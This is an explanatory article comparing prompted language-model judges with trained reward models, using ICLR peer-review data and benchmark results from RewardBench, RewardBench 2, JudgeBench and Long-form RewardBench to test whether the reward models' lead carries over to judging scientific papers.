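# Large language models as judges of scientific papers: agreement with human reviewers and comparison with trained reward models

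## Two ways of making a model judge a paper

A large language model can judge a scientific paper in two ways. A prompted judge, which much of the literature calls "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general-purpose model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude that receives the paper with written instructions and returns a review with scores. A reward model is first trained on judgments that people have already made, so that its scores resemble theirs. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where such scores serve as the reward that another model is trained to increase.

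*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a system that writes research papers, says that prompted judges lag behind trained ones. It cites RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, as evidence. The significance of this claim depends on what a reviewer of papers does and how each kind of judge is made.

### What a conference reviewer fills in

Much of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR runs its reviewing on the OpenReview website and publishes the reviews, authors' replies and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that few venues do this. It lets researchers build datasets that aren't limited to accepted papers.

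Each submission has three to five reviewers, most often four. Each reviewer writes a summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and gives five numbers.

| Score | Scale in 2024 and 2025 | What the reviewer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) | Whether the methods hold up and the evidence supports the central claims |
| Presentation | 1 to 4 | The quality of the presentation |
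| Contribution | 1 to 4 | What the paper adds to its research area |
| Confidence | 1 to 5 | How sure the reviewer is, and how carefully he or she checked the details |
| Overall rating | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 | Whether the conference should take the paper |

On the overall scale, a 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 means marginally above it, so the smallest step on the scale matters most. Reviewers could not give a 4 or a 7. For 2026, ICLR changed the permitted values to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so ratings from 2025 and 2026 are not on the same scale.

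The numbers reflect two rather different judgments. The chairs of ICLR 2027 separate correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) from significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They consider correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective.

After the first reviews, the authors reply and reviewers may revise their ratings. In 2025 about a quarter of the ratings changed, nearly all of them upwards. OpenReview shows only the final ratings, so ratings downloaded later are normally those reviewers settled on after reading the authors' replies and one another's opinions. In 2026, however, ICLR reset all scores to their state before the replies after reviewers' identities leaked. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, then weighs the reviews, and the paper is rejected or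 accepted as a poster or an oral presentation. Some years also have a "spotlight" rank between poster and oral. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 1,807 posters, 367 spotlights, 86 orals and 3,438 rejections; its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 5,120 posters, 223 orals and no spotlights.

The official acceptance rate for 2026 is 27.4% of all valid submissions, including the thousands that authors withdrew. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted, so a judge that rejected every one of them would have been right 61% of the time.

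### Why people want a machine to do it

The most obvious reason to have models judge papers is the number of submissions. ICLR had about 7,400 in 2024, 11,700 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026. For the 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). The chairs for 2027 doubt that a field with many more newcomers than experts has enough qualified reviewers, and they have capped submissions at 20 papers per author. Some reviewers probably already rely on language models. Under ICLR's 2026 guide, they may use them as a writing aid if they disclose it, but the organisers also ran two detectors over every review and alerted area chairs to those that both detectors flagged as wholly machine-written.

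Such judges are also useful to authors, because a machine can comment on a draft the same day, months before any reviewer sees it. In *AI-Driven Review Systems*, Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024) put early feedback first among their reasons for building such a system. They also hoped to help readers find good papers among the hundreds of thousands that appear online each year.

Weng and colleagues needed a judge to help train CycleResearcher, a language model that writes papers. CycleResearcher drafts three papers for each list of references, and a second model, CycleReviewer, scores them. The highest-scoring draft becomes the good example and the lowest-scoring one the bad example for the next round of training. With over 4,000 reference lists, using human reviewers would be impractical. A mistake by the judge also does more harm here than one bad review would, because the writing model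 learns from it.

### The prompted judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model whose prompt explains how to evaluate a text, with no further training for the task. The prompt has to include anything specific to ICLR reviewing that the model didn't learn in its original training.

*PaperScorer* (2026) contains a short example, which its authors ran with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The prompt assigns the model the role of an ICLR reviewer and gives the location of the paper's text and of images of its pages. Then come eleven fields to fill in:

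- a decision, accept or reject
- an overall rating from 0 to 10, a confidence score, and the three sub-scores from 1 to 4
- a summary of two or three sentences
- numbered strengths, weaknesses and questions, with specifics from the paper and no generic criticism
- missing references

The prompt in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) is longer. The model may use only the supplied material, should reason briefly before giving each score, and should aim for a review of 500 to 1,500 words. The attachments are the conference's reviewer guide, area chair guide, code of ethics and code of conduct, along with statistics from the previous year. Tyser and colleagues used nearly the same attachments in 2024 to correct inflated and overconfident scores.

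Of these attachments, the statistics probably improve the model's scores the most. Other researchers copy the wording of the review form into the prompt, as *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024) does for the sub-scores and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) does for the overall rating. But a model cannot tell from the phrase "marginally above the acceptance threshold" where ICLR's threshold lies or how harshly its reviewers mark, whereas last year's statistics give it at least a hint. Because prompts differ in these ways, two teams that both report on "GPT-4 as a reviewer" may have tested quite different judges.

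### The reward model

Reward models come from chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two answers to the same request they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot is then trained on the reward model's scores, which are far cheaper than collecting more human opinions. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, describes the data as trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

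The usual design is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score *r(x, y)* of answer *y* to prompt *x*. No written assessment comes out. What connects the scores to human choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

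The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. If the model scores the first answer at 1.5 and the second at 0.3, the difference is 1.2. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is then σ(1.2) = 1/(1 + 0.301), or about 0.77.

Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the following loss, averaged over all the pairs, where *y_c* is the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one:

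$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the person in the example chose the first answer, the loss is about 0.26 and training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the person chose the second, the loss is about 1.46 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than three times as strongly.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, as Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability at 77%, so a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own. This is a limitation for judging papers, because a model trained this way could rank submissions, but nothing on its scale would correspond to ICLR's line between 5 and 6. Someone would have to draw that line afterwards. Another difficulty is that the two answers in a preference pair respond to the same request, while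 two conference submissions usually address different questions.

Reward models can also learn without pairs. Lambert describes a type that learns from texts individually labeled correct or incorrect. A model can learn from ratings too, which peer review supplies in large numbers.

### Written verdicts, single scores and comparisons

A generative reward model is a reward model that writes out an assessment before it gives its score or choice. A prompted judge also reads a text and produces a verdict with reasons, but the generative reward model has been trained to judge. The field uses these terms loosely. Lambert titles a section of his book "Generative Reward Modeling (a.k.a. LLM-as-a-judge)" and counts specially trained models as one variety among others. But finding out whether training helps requires distinguishing generative reward models from prompted judges.

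CycleReviewer is a generative reward model in this strict sense. Weng and colleagues started from Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, and trained it on the reviews and scores of 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024. Given a paper, it writes several reviews in order from the harshest reviewer to the most generous, each with sub-scores and an overall rating. A simulated senior reviewer then recommends a decision. The final score is the average of the overall ratings. The training does not use preference pairs or the Bradley-Terry formula.

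Any of these judges can work pointwise, scoring one text at a time on a fixed scale, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. The standard reward model learns from pairs but, once trained, scores one text at a time. On RewardBench, it scores the chosen and rejected answers separately and earns a point if the chosen one scores higher. A prompted judge more often gets both texts in a single prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known example from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, in which the model must ignore the order and length of the two answers, explain its reasoning, and then answer A, B or tie.

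The warning about order is there because a judge that reads two texts in sequence may favour one position. Careful testers swap the texts and check that the judge still prefers the same one, a property called position-swap consistency. A reward model that scores each text separately passes this check automatically.

ICLR's own ratings are pointwise, so a judge must get the level right as well as the order to reproduce them. Pairwise comparison requires only the order, but it can take many more judgments. The 13,763 papers that received a decision in 2026 make about 95 million pairs, so in practice one compares a sample of pairs and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate a ranking. Tyser and colleagues used this method on a small scale to rank reviewers instead of papers. They had human experts choose between two anonymous reviews of the same paper, then applied the formula to those choices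 to rank human and machine reviewers together.

### The claim and its premises

In the related-work section of *CycleResearcher*, Weng and colleagues write that when language models act as judges, even the most advanced, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, "still lag behind reward models specifically trained for the task, as seen in RewardBench". They say this gap "highlights the challenge of achieving human-level judgment and reasoning in AI-driven ...". They present CycleReviewer as the contrast, but give no figures in this passage.

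Much hangs on the words "the task". On RewardBench the task is to pick the better of two answers to a chatbot's user. In a paragraph on the automated evaluation of research papers, a reader will naturally take it to be reviewing. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. On RewardBench, general-purpose models with a judging prompt score below trained reward models.
2. The gap carries over from chatbot answers to scientific papers.
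3. Training a model on peer reviews closes it.

The first point is documented but dated, since the 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini have had several successors. But Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, still writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on such tests.

Weng and colleagues offer no argument for the second premise. RewardBench does not support it either, because it consists of chat, safety, mathematics and programming items and contains no papers.

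The third premise does not follow from the other two. The reward models on RewardBench learned mostly from preferences between chatbot answers, while CycleReviewer learned from reviews, so success with one kind of training is weak evidence for success with the other. But the third premise also has support that does not depend on the other two, however strong or weak that evidence is. Weng and colleagues compared CycleReviewer directly with prompted models on ICLR papers and found that CycleReviewer's scores were closer to those of human reviewers.

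## How prompted models and reward models score on RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench because the reward models used to train chatbots had received far less testing than the chatbots themselves. They looked for pairs of answers in which the chosen answer is better than the rejected one for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the rejected answer. A model's score is the percentage of pairs for which it prefers the chosen answer, so guessing yields about 50%.

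### What RewardBench contains

The core of the benchmark has 2,985 items in four sections. Chat (358 items) mostly pairs a good answer with a much weaker one, for example an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. In Chat Hard (456 items), the two answers are closer in quality, or the rejected one reads well but answers a slightly different question. Safety (740 items) covers requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless requests that contain alarming words but should be answered. Reasoning (1,431 items) pairs correct solutions to math problems with flawed ones, and correct code with buggy code that often differs by only a word or two.

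A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains over 17,000 items from older collections of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues put the highest reachable accuracy on some of these collections at 60 to 70%, because the people who labelled them often disagreed. They therefore gave the section half the weight of the others:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

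Chat Hard's items put prompted judges at a disadvantage. Of the 456 items, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which was designed to fool prompted judges. But reward models get these items wrong too. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked fifth among the open models in the RewardBench paper, got 31% right on the largest group of them, far below chance.

### Where the gap was in 2024

Lambert and colleagues left closed models out of their paper because outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, and listed them only on a public leaderboard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for both kinds of judge. Among the prompted models, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.8, GPT-4o 86.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.2. The reward models scored higher, with 90.4 for ArmoRM, 92.0 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and 93.8 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The Skywork model's error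 rate was 6.2%, less than half of GPT-4o's 13.3%. On this test, Weng and colleagues were right about the models of 2024.

Lambert and colleagues published the full breakdown by section only for open models, so only those models can be used to see which sections produced the gap. The best of them, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and is built on Meta's Llama 3. The natural comparison is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a judging prompt. The last column of the table adds DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer prompted model that Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Rubrics*. They did not test it on Prior Sets, and they held back 100 items per section for another purpose.

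| Section | ArmoRM (reward model) | Llama 3 70B (prompted) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 97.6 | 95.0 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 58.9 | 80.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 69.2 | 88.1 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 78.5 | 95.5 |
| Prior Sets | 74.3 | 70.4 | not tested |

The prompted Llama 3 scored as well as the reward model on ordinary chat answers, but 18 points lower on Chat Hard, 19 lower on Reasoning and 23 lower on Safety. Safety, where the gap is widest, also depends most on convention, because whether a chatbot should refuse a borderline request is a matter of policy. A reward model can learn the expected policy from thousands of labelled refusals, while a prompted judge may apply a different one unless the prompt spells it out.

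DeepSeek-V4-Flash made up most of the difference. It averaged 89.7 over the four core sections, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM and 93.8 for Skywork, and it scored higher than ArmoRM in Chat Hard.

Training a model to judge did not guarantee a high score on RewardBench, even in 2024. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to write and score evaluations, scored 75.3, about the same as the prompted Llama 3 (75.4). The models that Lambert and colleagues found in the lead were reward models that output a single number.

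### Overlap between training data and the test

A model can also score high on a public test because it has seen the answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, note that the strongest model gets up to 97% of RewardBench's mathematics and programming items right. They suspect that training data inflates the scores, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the mathematics items. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* refers to RewardBench's "known data contamination issues" and includes a second average that excludes the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less well for other developers' reward models than for their own. They read this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

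These remarks are based on patterns in the scores or on common practice, not on specific test items found in a reward model's training data, so we can't tell from them how many of Skywork's 93.8 points came from overlap. Lambert and colleagues do report a milder case, in which developers trained UltraRM and PairRM on the training portions of the same collections that supply Prior Sets. This is legitimate, but it gives these models practice on the same kind of item.

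Other benchmarks offer an indirect check, since a model that scores well because the items are familiar should do worse elsewhere. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports scores on the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and on RMB. One part of PPE uses people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and the other pairs correct with incorrect answers to exam-style questions. RMB is a broader collection of chatbot answers.

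| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average without RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.8 | 66.1 | 59.8 | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 65.3 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 64.9 |

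(The paper prints 63.2 as Claude's average, but its own three columns come to 64.9.)

The model with the highest RewardBench score has the lowest average on the other three tests, and GPT-4o has the highest. We would expect this if overlap had inflated the reward models' scores, but two details weaken that inference. Malik and colleagues point out that language-model judges chose the preferred answers in RMB, which may well favour GPT-4o, another such judge. And on the correctness part of PPE, where the answer key doesn't depend on taste, ArmoRM and Nemotron score slightly higher than all three prompted models. The prompted models lead most clearly in predicting human votes, which is surprising because reward models are trained to predict human preferences.

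### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from prompts that reward-model developers were unlikely to have seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed to chatbots, and the team checked the set for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models that do well on the original RewardBench score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

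The prompts fall into six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts): the wrong answers contain factual errors, often deep in the text.
- Precise instruction following (160): only one answer obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u".
- Math (183): the questions range from school physics and geometry to college calculus.
- Safety (450): the judge has to recognise when a refusal is right.
- Focus (495): the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.
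- Ties (102): a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the right ones should score close together.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

Reward models scored each answer as usual. For general-purpose models, Malik and colleagues tried two methods: the model either chose the best of all four answers or rated each one separately from 1 to 10, with the highest rating winning. Answers often received the same rating, and a two-way tie for first place earned half a point. Malik and colleagues reported each model's better score from the two methods because there is no settled way to prompt a judge. This slightly favours the prompted models, but some providers' safety filters may have interfered with requests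 in the Safety domain.

The highest score went to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from the second generation of Skywork's reward models.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | LMUnit (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
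| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Skywork leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points on average, but without the Focus domain the lead would shrink to 2 points (81.3 versus 79.3). In Math, Gemini leads by 12 points. Skywork's overall lead is also specific to one reward model. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of the same size, scored 78.4, below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

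Malik and colleagues mark LMUnit with an asterisk as a language-model judge, like Gemini and Claude, but the company Contextual AI trained it specifically for judging. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the reward models. If LMUnit counts as a language-model judge, the best such judge in Malik and colleagues' table trails the best reward model by 2 points, but the best prompted model trails by 4.6.

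#### Old models on new prompts

RewardBench 2 also helps show whether overlap between training data and test prompts explains the reward models' lead. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the leader in the 2024 comparison above, scored 75.8 on it. Chen and colleagues report 64.9 for GPT-4o and 64.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Memorised test items can hardly explain this 11-point gap, because most of the prompts had not yet appeared when Skywork trained its model. The 2024 reward models were therefore better than the prompted models of that year, at least on this family of tests.

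But part of the advantage comes from training on similar items. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two collections of preferences and reported the best run for each. With the collection Skywork had assembled, accuracy was 92.3 in Focus and 62.5 in Factuality. With the Tulu preference mix, it was 76.2 in Focus and 75.4 in Factuality. A reward model's strengths therefore depend heavily on the preferences it was trained on.

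The Tulu mix links the two kinds of judge, because its 270,000 preferences came from GPT-4o, which Malik and colleagues' group had prompted to compare answers. The reward model trained on them averaged 69.4 on RewardBench 2, above GPT-4o's 64.9. Perhaps training on so many verdicts averaged out some of GPT-4o's mistakes, although choosing the best of several runs also raised the reward model's score.

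#### How much depends on the prompt

The way Malik and colleagues built the Factuality domain suggests that a prompted judge's score depends a good deal on its instructions. They used GPT-4o to label the answers as accurate or inaccurate. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four answers was the most accurate, and removed the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already picked the answer counted as correct on every remaining item, but it scored only 73.3 in Factuality when they tested it as a judge. The difference may come from the wording of the prompt, the use of ratings instead of a direct choice, or chance variation between runs. It is larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best reward model.

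The procedure also limits this domain's answer key to items on which two language models agreed. These items were only spot-checked, whereas every Math item was checked by hand.

#### What a higher score is worth

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 are generally also more useful for best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per question on seven other tests. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

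In reinforcement learning, however, a higher score on RewardBench 2 did not always lead to a better chatbot. Researchers used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, which started with an average of 54.1 on a set of tests. Nine of the reward models, all built on the chatbot's own model family and trained on similar prompts, raised its average to about 60, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69. A reward model that scored higher, at 72.9, but was built on a different version of Llama raised the average only to 54.5.

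CycleResearcher, which learns from its judge's choices among drafts, resembles both of these cases. Its developers could not tell which judge to use from a lead of a few points on RewardBench.

### JudgeBench

Many RewardBench items depend on tone, relevance or policy. Tan and colleagues wanted to test only whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. These gave 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, of which 154 cover general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so their styles are similar and give a judge little help.

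Tan and colleagues show prompted judges each pair of answers in both orders and count the item as wrong if the verdict changes. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A reward model scores each answer separately and has to be right only once, so guessing gives it 50%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for prompted judges too, which makes the weaker ones look closer to guessing than they are.

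Even so, the models of 2024 did poorly. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 47.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because the difficult answers it judged were its own. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude's answers, Claude's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o scored 53.9%. GPT-4o also did worse, at 50.9%, when the prompt made it name the better answer straight away, without first working out its own answer.

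The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%. Reward models had led on RewardBench, but on correctness they did no better than the best general-purpose model of the time. They were much smaller, however. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.3%, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 40.9% with a judging prompt, though some of that difference is due to the stricter scoring of prompted judges.

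Models trained to write judgments had mixed results. Several older ones, including Prometheus 2 and JudgeLM, scored between 25% and 40%. Two that Skywork trained from Llama 3.1 outscored the original models by about 13 points at 8 billion parameters and 5 points at 70 billion, so training seems to help weaker models more.

The biggest improvement came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Without further training as a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. At the high setting, it judged every programming pair correctly, while none of the five reward models exceeded 55%. Tan and colleagues also had several models solve the questions, and a model's accuracy as a solver was close to its accuracy as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of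 the pairs correctly. When the criterion is correctness, improving a model's problem-solving probably improves its judging too.

Reward models have also improved since then. Chen and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2-8B at 80.0 on JudgeBench and Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba given a judging prompt, at 80.8.

### Prompted models since 2025

One problem with the claim that the gap persists is that some 2026 papers use older prompted models in their comparisons. The main table in Chen and colleagues' paper, which covers RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, includes the newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, but its only prompted closed models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the same two closed models and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

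On RewardBench 2, GPT-4o scores 19 points below Skywork-Reward-V2-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scores 4.6 points below it, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 in Chen and colleagues' own run, 3 points below it. Treating GPT-4o as typical of prompted judges therefore makes the gap look several times larger than it is for newer models. These scores still fit, but only barely, Lambert's 2026 statement that generative judges tend to trail reward models.

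Two groups then closed the remaining gap without training any weights. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a written procedure for judging and a library of checklists, scoring rules and tools to consult when needed. This raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 81.1 to 85.0, slightly above Skywork-Reward-V2-8B. Pasting the same kind of material straight into the prompt lowered the score to 77.7, so adding instructions doesn't always help. They built the library partly from the documentation of existing benchmarks, which may have made the guidance fit these tests unusually well.

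Yue and colleagues fitted the instructions more closely to the test. For each domain, they set aside 100 items with known answers. They used a language model to analyze the judge's handling of these items and write several versions of a judging procedure, then kept the version that performed best. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the remaining items with this procedure in its prompt, and its average on RewardBench 2 rose from 68.3 to 86.8. They left out Ties, so the fair comparison is with Skywork-Reward-V2-8B's average of 84.7 on the other five domains, although that average includes the items Yue and colleagues set aside.

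The largest gain was in precise instruction following, where the score rose from 45.0 to 76.1. Safety rose almost as much, from 68.0 to 96.4, which suggests that the model had mostly lacked the benchmark's rules on what to refuse. The instructions that the language model wrote from 100 labelled Safety items supplied those rules. It is debatable whether the result still counts as a prompted judge, because the model's weights did not change but the instructions came from the same kind of labelled data that a reward model learns from.

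Yue and colleagues also tried writing new criteria for each question, which helped little or lowered scores. The small model Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0 to 50.6 when it used criteria it had written itself, often because they were too rigid or left out what separated the answers.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, on a test named IF-RewardBench, includes newer closed models. The judge ranks answers by how well they follow instructions, and its score is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.51 and GPT-5-mini 0.46, while Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scored 0.13 and LMUnit 0.08. Yet Skywork-Reward-V2-8B had scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro in the instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are the lighter, cheaper versions in their families. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic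 Reward from Preferences* reports a RewardBench or JudgeBench score for any closed flagship model released after 2024.

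## Whether RewardBench results apply to scientific papers

Weng and colleagues assume that reward models' lead over prompted models on chatbot answers extends to papers. That is true only if whatever gave the reward models their lead also matters for papers. The lead might well extend to papers if it came from detecting more errors, but not if it came from having learned which requests a chatbot should refuse.

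### How a pair of chat answers differs from a pair of papers

Both answers in a RewardBench pair respond to the same prompt, but two conference submissions have no common prompt to judge them against. Researchers who want comparable papers have to match them by field and date, as *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) does.

Papers are also much longer than the answers in most reward-model benchmarks, which run to tens or hundreds of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A reviewer may have to compare a claim in the introduction with a table in the appendix to find a paper's main flaw.

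The most important difference is that the better chat answer is usually better in a way that someone can check. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 this way because they regard preferences between answers as subjective. In the instruction-following domain, a program checks whether an answer obeys the rule added to the prompt, and in the safety domain, they were cautious about requests on which users might disagree. But reviewers of papers have to rate significance, which ICLR's chairs call entirely subjective and experts often disagree about.

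The Prior Sets section of the original RewardBench included contested judgments. ArmoRM led the prompted Llama 3 by only 4 points on that section, far less than on Chat Hard, Reasoning or Safety. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it gives no reason to expect a large gap between trained reward models and prompted LLMs where experts disagree.

### The case for transfer

Judging may still be largely one skill, because any judge has to read closely, keep the criteria in mind and notice mistakes. A model that overlooks a wrong calculation in a half-page answer will probably overlook one in a paper too. Benchmark scores also predict some kinds of performance outside the benchmark. RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N results, and Malik and colleagues found that scores in the Math domain also predicted how well a reward model selected computer programs. Factuality scores were the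 best predictor overall.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. It tested 19 judges on research reports written by AI systems, and their performance correlated strongly with their scores on both versions of RewardBench. The paper calls performance on such benchmarks an "effective proxy" for judging reports.

A correlation across many models doesn't show which kind of judge is better, however. It can be high because strong models beat weak ones on both chat answers and reports, even if reward models beat prompted models on chat answers but trail them on reports. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B leads Gemini 2.5 Flash on RewardBench 2 by 84.1 to 77.7, but on the reports it averaged 61.6 and Gemini 78.9.

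### The case against transfer

Even within RewardBench 2, the ranking of the models depends on the domain. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in Math and last in Focus. Five different models lead the six domains.

Skywork-Reward-V2-8B has its largest lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in Focus, a domain that has little to do with reviewing. The wrong answers in Focus miss the user's question, but a paper isn't written to answer a user's question. Math and Factuality are closer to what a reviewer does when checking correctness, and Gemini averages 82.7 over these two domains, compared with 81.1 for Skywork. Someone else might pick other domains, but if the choice can change which model leads, the overall score is a poor guide to a domain that the benchmark leaves out, such as scientific papers.

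Presentation can also distort a reward model's scores. An updated version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 on RewardBench but only 42.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, according to figures reprinted in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). In the hard pairs, the correct answer has the plainer style, so a score below 50% suggests that the model often rated a polished wrong answer higher. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scores 86.5% on the same part, so a reward model can avoid this weakness. Skywork's developers wrote in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that it was unclear whether high RewardBench scores reflected overfitting or a better training signal.

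### Long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on prompts that call for long answers. Its five sections cover general questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing assignments and mathematical reasoning. The chosen answers average about 3,200 tokens, and those in the reasoning section about 6,200.

In the first four sections, language models determined which answer counts as best. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. Huang and colleagues then picked one answer at random and three that had scored lower, and kept the item only if Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the chosen answer to all three. The judge must pick the best of the four, as in RewardBench 2. In the reasoning section, automatic checks separated correct from incorrect solutions, and the judge chooses between two solutions.

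| Judge | Questions | Retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-3B (reward model) | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Ai2's Llama-3.1-70B (reward model) | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
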